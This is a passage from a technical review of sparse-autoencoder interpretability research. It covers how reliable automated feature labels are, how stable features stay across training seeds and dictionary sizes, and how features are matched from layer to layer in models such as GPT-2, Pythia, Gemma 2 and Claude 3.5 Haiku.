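If a score measures the quality of a label, it should be hard to score well without reading the label. Chen (2026) tested this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. In the tests for GPT-2 small, inactive excerpts had 3.6 marked tokens on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marked tokens reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over active and inactive excerpts, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The rule relied on knowing how many marked tokens the inactive excerpts had, but a version without that information still reached 0.905.

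This result means that a score of 0.84 on these tests is not, by itself, evidence that a label is informative. It doesn't prove that the language models were counting marks, and the score of the one model Chen retested stayed about the same when he removed the cue. He also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. On text without such cues, a commercial scoring model's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The labels were therefore informative, but the correlation was modest. Chen recommends that every paper report the best score obtainable without the label next to the score obtained with it.

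Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a different control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar scale, so the models could no longer predict text. They then trained SAEs on these models and labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE in the usual way. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a further control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

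The likely explanation is that a random network still treats the same word the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one word. Such a feature is easy to label and predict. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A good score therefore shows that a label matches some regular pattern of activity, but that pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

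The control has limits, because scores differed more between trained and random versions of small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. However, Chen cites a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), as finding that SAEs with random feature directions also score close to trained ones.

### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Arithmetic is one of the few subjects where researchers can check a feature's label against every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which transcoder features were active on each. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers had first concluded, from ordinary text that activated the feature, that it represented a sum ending in 5.

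The wrong label fits every active example because, whenever the feature is active on a correct sum, the answer that follows ends in 5. But ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, including 2 + 3 and 7 + 8, and the label is wrong about at least eight of them. Random inactive excerpts would hardly ever reveal this, because few of them contain a sum.

The wrong label also misplaces the feature in the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude first looks up combinations such as 6 and 9, then passes the result to separate features for sums ending in 5. Labelling a lookup feature "sum ends in 5" would merge these two steps. People rather than an automated explainer made this error, and the researchers expect worse confusion on subjects such as refusals, where no one can list every input.

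Their other example is about features narrower than their obvious label. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each feature covers a different kind of context. A researcher who studied one prompt and labelled a feature "say 'during'" would wrongly expect it to be active on all the other eleven. Larger transcoders made the problem worse, because their features were more specific.

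Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping related features by hand. They acknowledge that it complicates studying how a mechanism generalises, since different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

### Recognising unanswerable questions in new domains

The tests so far start from a feature and check whether its label fits. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) instead started from a concept and looked for features that track it. The concept was answerability, or whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used a version of Gemma 2 tuned to follow instructions, with public SAEs of about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31.

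They first searched for single features that could separate answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the whole residual stream. At layer 31, the best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and the probes about 90%. The probes had an advantage because they had many more parameters to fit to the same data.

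They then applied the same features and probes, without retraining, to four other kinds of question:

- On IDK, a dataset in the style of SQuAD, a few features did as well as the probe.
- On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about passages, the features did badly.
- On equations, such as "n * t =" where the prompt never gives a value for t, several features and the probe did well at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20.
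- On questions about the age of a real celebrity or an unknown person, some features did well and the probe did badly.

Neither method was reliably better outside its original domain. Combining several features helped on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. When Heindrich and colleagues searched on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, the results on other datasets were often considerably worse. They suspect the cause is the BoolQ data, where unanswerable questions were made by pairing questions with the wrong passages, which is only one way a question can be unanswerable.

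Layer 20 contained good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can miss features that generalise, but the model may instead have no general feature for answerability, only separate ones for missing facts, undefined variables and unfamiliar names. Finding a good feature for each dataset doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a dictionary of 131,000 features gives the search many chances to find one that suits a single dataset.

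### The same sentence in another language or script

Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word, so Serbian text provides an unusually clean test of whether a feature follows meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that a Serbian sentence shares more active SAE features with the same sentence in the other script than with a paraphrase in the same script. The overlap between scripts was greater in larger models.

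Karne (2026) extended the test to labels in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. The study used Gemma-3-27B, public SAEs for it and 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a reworded version of each. To compare two sentences, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. This overlap averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences. The English-Russian overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57. Some features therefore respond to meaning even when the language, script and wording all change.

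For the labels, Karne chose features that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version, and whose automated label described a topic rather than a language or a spelling. Such a label implies that the feature should be active on the Serbian version too. The table gives the share of cases in which it was not:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
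|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

By layer 53, the features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the reworded English ones. They also missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script. This order matches how common each form is on the web, where English accounts for 40–45% of pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, most of it in Latin script. The features' labels don't indicate any of these differences.

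The difference between the two Serbian scripts is a firmer result than the gap between English and Serbian. Karne selected features that already worked in English and Russian, which lowers the miss rates for those two languages, and describes the gap as an upper bound. The study also recorded activity only at the last token, so a feature for musical instruments that was active only in the middle of a sentence would count as a miss. Neither issue favours one Serbian script by design.

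Karne concludes that the features carry over better than their labels do. Part of that contrast arises because the two are judged by different standards. The overlap of 0.39 is compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, while the labels are compared with the perfect accuracy they imply. On unrelated sentences, the same features were inactive in 77–96% of cases, so even a miss rate of 35% is far from random.

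Karne tested the labels more directly by checking 60 misses by hand, and judged that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But only 58% of the missed sentences contained the label's concept, even partly. In the others, the feature had been active on English text that its label didn't fit, so the label was already incomplete in English. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness", for example, was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

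### Grammatical features shared by many languages

The results for grammar are more encouraging. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using mainly English text. For each language and grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a probe on sentences annotated by linguists. They then estimated which 32 SAE features most influenced each probe.

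For the same concept, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Ablating every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

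These results don't contradict Karne's. Brinkmann and colleagues searched for features that were influential in many languages and found some, while Karne took features that worked in two languages and counted how often they failed in a third. Brinkmann and colleagues also identified the grammatical features from annotated sentences in each language, not from automated labels.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish, because a feature that influences a probe may not influence what the model writes. Forcing one feature to a high or low value was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. For some concepts a single feature was not enough, and some attempts produced nonsense. They also had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept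 and language, so even a feature shared across languages may need separate calibration in each one.

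## Retraining the dictionary to see whether the feature returns

Since labels can score well even for a network with random weights, researchers also check whether a feature returns when they retrain the SAE from a new seed. If it returns, the model's activations and the training method probably determine it. If it doesn't, the feature and any circuit that includes it may be accidents of one training run.

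### How to match two dictionaries

SAEs that start from different seeds learn their features in different orders, so researchers have to match the features by direction:

1. Train two SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, with identical settings except for the seed.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature in the first SAE and every feature in the second. It is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.
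3. Pair the features.
4. Count the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7.

There are two common ways to do the third step. The Hungarian algorithm gives every feature exactly one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if that one is already paired with another feature.

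Suppose that activations have three dimensions. The first SAE has the features a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the second has b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and b₃ = (0, 0.6, −0.8). All six have length 1, so their cosine similarities are simply their dot products:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0.17 | 0.96 | −0.28 |

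Nearest-neighbour matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and both a₂ and a₃ with b₂, so all three features count as having returned. The Hungarian algorithm can use b₂ only once. Pairing a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃ gives a total of 0.96 + 0.80 − 0.28 = 1.48, while pairing a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂ gives 0.96 + 0.60 + 0.96 = 2.52. The algorithm chooses the second option because its total is higher, but a₂'s score of 0.60 misses the threshold, so only two of the three features count.

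The choice of matching method makes little difference in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. The choice of summary matters more. Some papers report the mean similarity of the Hungarian pairs without applying a threshold. In the example, that mean is 0.84, although only 67% of the features returned.

A match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is very unlikely to be chance. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, put the average similarity of two random directions in 512 dimensions at about 0.035, ignoring the sign. The two matched features may still differ in what activates them.

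### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose used a strict version of the test. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two of their 32,000-feature SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Both the model and the dictionary were larger in the second case, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

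They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that falls to zero.

The overlap fell when the dictionary had more features or when more of them could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs, which rely on a sparsity penalty, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest activations on each token. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

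Features found in many of the nine SAEs tended to have better labels, but some found in only one had good labels too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs for their contrast, so the pairs are not typical, but they show that a single SAE can miss a feature people would find meaningful.

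This is strong evidence that a single dictionary is not a complete list of a model's features. It is weaker evidence that no complete list exists, because each SAE might have found a different part of it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, thought this conclusion was too pessimistic. They reported a mean matched similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model's activations, and found that dictionaries with higher scores also had more similar labels. A mean of 0.80 is compatible with a shared fraction of 42%, as the three-feature example shows. Song and colleagues also argued that consistency is worth measuring because, if features return reliably, researchers can reuse their labels instead of interpreting each new SAE from scratch.

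### Which features return

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, and the average was about 75%. That rate is much higher than 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model was different and the test compared only decoder directions.

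Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it returned in at most 5% (here, four or fewer). About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

To compare how much stable and unstable features mattered, the researchers switched off random samples of each and put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they switched off four times as many of them. Even then, the reconstruction barely changed and the model's predictions became only slightly worse. Switching off the smaller number of stable features did far more damage.

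Stable and unstable features also had different labels. Among features whose labels scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to spellings, such as words starting with "Tro", and stable ones to expressions such as "no longer". Using only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

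These results make the instability less worrying for researchers who want to know what drives a model's ordinary predictions, but they are less reassuring for anyone studying a rare behaviour. The tests removed random groups of features and averaged the effects over ordinary web text, so a particular unstable feature could still matter a great deal on a few prompts.

Retraining also revealed a problem that label scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many labels still had high detection scores, but very few features were stable across retraining.

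### Two sets of axes for one plane

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. The second case could arise even in a plane. For example, one SAE might have three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might have three pointing at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can represent any point in the plane exactly, with at most two features active and no negative activations. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match.

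For example, the first SAE represents the point (1, 0) with one feature at strength 1, while the second needs two features, at 60° and 300°, each at strength 1. For the point at 60° on the unit circle, the second SAE needs one feature and the first needs two. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, the two SAEs have the same average loss, and the seed determines which one training produces.

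Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE filled fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, and the main directions of the region they filled also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. The region therefore stayed much the same across SAEs even though the individual features changed. However, it is much larger than a plane. Its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions in use, was 59–65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features.

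Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions and twenty lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but features in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. Instability can therefore occur even where definite features exist, because a standard SAE may be unable to pick them out. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

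### Good reconstruction with different features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features of an SAE that reconstructs well would still change with more training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. One of their measures, loss recovered, is 1 if a model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from its own activations. For BatchTopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered came within 0.007 of the reference on average after 5 million tokens, and within 0.002 after 25 million.

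The features took much longer to settle. The table gives the share that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and the share that also had a similarity above 0.7 in both:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
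| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is a weak sign that two features agree. In one such ReLU pair, the 5-million-token feature responded to medical topics, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The strict figures measure how closely a smaller run matches a larger one, so they are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. They may also overestimate agreement between seeds. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

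They also prove that the features of a smaller and a larger run must converge as both receive more data, provided that four conditions hold:

- Both runs minimise the same loss, with the same architecture and the same mix of data.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over all the data that the sample represents.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
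- Every dictionary with the lowest possible loss has the same features, apart from their order, and clearly different dictionaries do clearly worse.

Random sampling and careful set-up can satisfy the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, since Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training runs settling in different local optima. The last fails in the plane, where two different dictionaries are equally good. More data cannot fix either problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% as training approached 10 billion tokens.

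A low reconstruction error therefore shows only that an SAE's dictionary as a whole can rebuild the activations, and is no evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features.

### The same dictionary with different activity

Even if every feature returns, two SAEs may use them differently. Suppose a dictionary contains all six directions from the plane. It can exactly reconstruct the point at 30° from the features at 0° and 120°, from those at 60° and 300°, or from those at 0° and 60°. All three combinations use two features, and a TopK SAE has no penalty on feature strength that would favour one of them.

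Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that similar dictionaries do not guarantee similar activations. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the mean similarity of matched features was 0.81, but only 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. Each SAE used 40 features per token, so the two shared about 23.

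This matters for circuits because an attribution graph starts from the features active on a single prompt, so two researchers with very similar dictionaries could draw different graphs of the same computation. Nelson and colleagues regard stability between runs as a "bare minimum" for interpretability and argue that two different candidate mechanisms cannot both be correct. The plane example suggests that instability is sometimes less serious, since both dictionaries describe the plane accurately, although it would be a mistake to treat either set of axes as the model's own.

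### The case for true features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a model has one correct dictionary of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed dictionary, and that these features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations and strengths. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe all the activations exactly with as few active features. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only by using at least twice as many features on some inputs.

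Their second result is that an SAE too small to hold the full list should, with the right sparsity, find the most common features, and a larger one should find those and some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data.

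If the theory is right, the features that return should be the common ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active more often. The theory would also change how to interpret the falling overlap in larger dictionaries, because the shared fraction can fall while the number of shared features grows. The 42% shared in Paulo and Belrose's smaller dictionary is about 13,800 features, and the 30% shared in the larger one is about 39,000, although the models differed.

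The evidence on dictionary size is mixed, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries four times larger, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Peng and colleagues' proofs assume that activations are sums of a few features, and their experiments did not cover the token-by-token activity inside a chat model. Their results make it more plausible that true features exist, mainly for common concepts, but do not show that any particular SAE feature is a true feature.

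### Ways to make features more stable

One option is to change the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

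The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, was almost as accurate as TopK and had a third as many unstable features.

Pooling avoids much of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the dictionaries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that returned most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its mean label score was slightly higher (0.85 compared with 0.82). The method requires training several SAEs, and the final round of training made some features less reproducible again. That suggests that discarding the less stable directions removes some that help with reconstruction.

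Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the proportion found with all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 in use in one comparison, against 16,384 without it. The number of features found with all three seeds therefore rose much less than the proportion, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect.

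*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ordinary SAE encoder's one-step estimate of the active features with a search for the best combination on each input, which takes more computation. Across GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two image models, the mean matched similarity was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six other types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The larger improvement was in how consistently features were active, which rose 13.3% over the best alternative.

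One of their control experiments shows that a consistency score can mislead, because near-duplicate features can raise it. Without a term that discourages similar features, the Pythia dictionary scored 0.84 instead of 0.81, but it contained 3,191 near-duplicates, compared with none under the full method. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between seeds correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the true features, but they note that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery. Two runs with the same flaw in their training method could learn the same wrong features.

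A more drastic approach is to adapt the language model to the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes work that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE while keeping the features close to perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description in terms of those features. But fine-tuning changes the model, so researchers would have to check whether the original model uses the same features.

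## Following a feature from layer to layer

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so even a feature that reappears every time the SAE is retrained is a finding about one layer. Circuits run through many layers, so to trace a concept from layer 7 to layer 8, a researcher has to know which feature at layer 8, if any, matches the one at layer 7.

### Why a feature might last or change

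Because layers only add to the residual stream, a direction should usually persist from one layer to the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) compared residual stream vectors at adjacent layers of six Pythia models, after subtracting each layer's average. The vectors were fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

However, later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote. For example, a neuron can read a direction and write its negative. Later layers can also leave a component intact but reduce its share of the stream. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the stream's vectors grow longer with depth. Attention heads and MLP layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so a component whose length stays fixed becomes a smaller part of what they read. A component of length 5 is a quarter as long as a vector of length 20, but only a twentieth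 as long as one of length 100. Finally, a layer could read a concept from one direction and write it back along another. The concept would survive, but a search for similar directions would miss it.

A failed match between layers is ambiguous. The model may no longer represent the concept, or may represent it elsewhere, or the two SAEs may have divided up the same activations differently, as SAEs trained with different seeds do even at a single layer.

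### Matching the dictionaries of different layers

The most direct approach is to pair the features of two layers as if they came from two training runs. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Mechanistic Permutability*. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Their method, SAE Match, gives every feature exactly one partner and minimises the total squared difference between the partners' weights, so it needs no text. Before matching, they multiplied each feature's decoder direction by its activation threshold and divided its encoder direction by the same threshold. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but lets the matching account for the growing size of the residual stream.

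A language model then judged whether the published labels of matched features had the same meaning. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning fell gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs of labels had the same meaning.

The failure in early layers may come from the SAEs. The ones that Balagansky and colleagues used had an average of 141 features active per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. On average, then, at least 82 of the features active at layer 2 must have inactive partners at layer 3, however good the matching is. Choosing SAEs with more even counts made the matched features better at predicting the next layer's activity. Early layers may also be harder for SAEs in general, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement there than in the middle layers between SAEs trained with different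 seeds.

Balagansky and colleagues also tried skipping a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, replaced each active feature with its match in the next layer's SAE, and decoded the result with that SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But it did no better than passing on the first SAE's reconstruction without matching, so the result mainly shows that a single layer changes the stream only slightly.

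Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also asked where a feature came from. They took a feature in the stream at the end of a layer and looked for the most similar decoder direction in three places: the stream before that layer, the output of the attention heads and the output of the MLP. Unlike SAE Match, this allows several features to have the same partner. The cosine similarities suggest an origin:

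| Close match in the earlier stream | Close match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | carried over from the previous layer |
| yes | yes | already present, then processed by this layer |
| no | yes | new at this layer |
| no | no | unexplained |

Repeating the search layer by layer produces a feature-flow graph, which traces one feature back through the model. Laptev and colleagues studied how features' origins change with depth by recording which matched predecessors were active on the same tokens as each feature, using web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern was unstable up to layer 5 and fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16, a growing share of features had an active predecessor only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 the MLP seemed to produce fewer new features.

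A long flow graph is weaker evidence than any one of its links. The search always returns a closest direction, even when the match is poor, and small differences can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.9 allows a turn of about 26 degrees, so four such steps could turn a direction by more than 90 degrees. The graph for one particle-physics feature at layer 24 includes a feature labelled as a reference to gauge symmetries, but also one labelled as attending to the word "paint". When Balagansky and colleagues chained matches between neighbouring layers, the chains worked over short distances but diverged over longer ones from direct matches between the two end layers.

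Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the links were causal by removing a feature's matched predecessor from the model's activity at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing just one had less effect. This is good evidence that the matches pick out paths the model uses, but it doesn't prove that the concept stayed the same. Removing a direction from the residual stream will weaken any later feature that reads a similar direction, whatever that feature represents.

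### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Paulo and Belrose heard from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They concluded that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this shared seed.

Two SAEs with the same size and seed start out with identical features, so their features would match perfectly between any two layers before either SAE had learned anything. Features that training barely changes would still match afterwards. The seed could also influence features that training does change, because SAEs that start from the same features are more likely to end up with the same set of axes when several sets describe the activity equally well. Similar labels don't rule out the seed as the cause of a match, because features with similar directions in similar streams will respond to similar text.

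The problem affects the estimate that features last about five layers and most of the similarity scores in the flow graphs, since the SAEs for both the stream and the MLP outputs came from Gemma Scope. Laptev and colleagues trained their own SAEs for the attention outputs, and matches with attention were rare. If those SAEs started from another seed, that alone could have reduced the matches, although a roughly similar pattern appeared in Llama Scope, a collection for a different model. The removal experiments are less affected, because they measure how the model's activity changes when a direction is removed, regardless of how the SAE learned it.

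One result suggests that the seed is not the whole explanation. When Balagansky and colleagues left the features unmatched, in their original order, the differences between layers were large, so most features had not simply kept their starting positions and directions. A sizeable minority could still have done so, because the result is an average. A simple check is to count the matched pairs with the same index number in both SAEs. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, random pairing would produce about one such pair, so hundreds would suggest that the seed was responsible.

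A clean test needs several SAEs with different seeds at every layer. It also needs a baseline, because even two SAEs for the same layer disagree. The invented match rates below show how the comparison would work:

| | Same layer | Adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 100% | 75% |
| Different seeds | 60% | 54% |

Retraining alone accounts for 40 of the 46 points lost, so the 54% doesn't mean that the model changes nearly half its features at each layer. The 75%, read alone, would overstate how often independently trained dictionaries agree. The dictionaries should also have the same size, the same training text and about the same number of active features per token, because otherwise a difference between SAEs could be mistaken for a difference between layers.

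### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching features between layers by training a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers. Each layer's vector was a separate training example, so the SAE had one set of features that it could use at any layer. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on at that token in all later layers.

Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. But on any single prompt, including a version of the sentence about John and Mary at the store, most were active at only one layer. The layer where a feature was active changed from token to token.

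To measure this, they treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and divided its variance on a single token by its variance over all tokens. If a feature is active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, the variance is 4 over both tokens and 0 within each, so the ratio is 0. If it were equally active at both layers on both tokens, both variances would be 4 and the ratio would be 1. Across eight models, including GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the average ratio was about 1–10%. By contrast, a typical feature's variance over all tokens was 54–88% of the variance for all features together, and this share tended to be higher in larger models.

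An inactive feature can still be present in the stream, so this is weaker evidence against persistence than it looks. Lawson and colleagues rescaled each vector to a standard size, and the SAE then kept only its 32 strongest features. If one layer writes a direction and later layers add much larger vectors, the direction can drop out of the top 32 without being erased. The experiment therefore measured how long a feature stays among the strongest, and later layers may be able to read it for much longer.

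Lawson and colleagues also considered whether the layers store the same concepts along different directions. They repeated the experiment on the smaller Pythia models with a tuned lens, a trained transformation that converts each layer's activity into the form used at the last layer. If changing directions were the main obstacle, features should then have lasted across many more layers. The spread on single tokens did increase, but the spread over all tokens fell, and the overall result stayed the same. Lawson and colleagues still regard the drift between layers as a significant obstacle to finding meaningful units with SAEs.

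### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap list Lawson and colleagues' paper among the evidence for a common objection to studying neurons, which is that neurons at different layers are hard to compare if representations change between layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this without an SAE by moving neurons' output vectors to other layers to see whether the vectors still meant the same thing there.

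They found that a neuron's output "keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers". In their terms, neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. If each layer encoded meaning in its own way, a vector that promotes "John" at layer 28 would promote something unrelated, or nothing, when added at layer 15. The result makes it unlikely that the encoding changes completely from layer to layer across most of the model, but "roughly" and "most" leave room for exceptions. A researcher who relies on one neuron would have to repeat the test for that neuron at the relevant layers.

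The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the vectors, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An informal explanation by Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes it as a separate matrix J for each layer, which holds that layer's average influence on the final one. With U for the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, the effect of a small vector w on the output words is roughly:

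effect of w at layer ℓ ≈ U · J_ℓ · w

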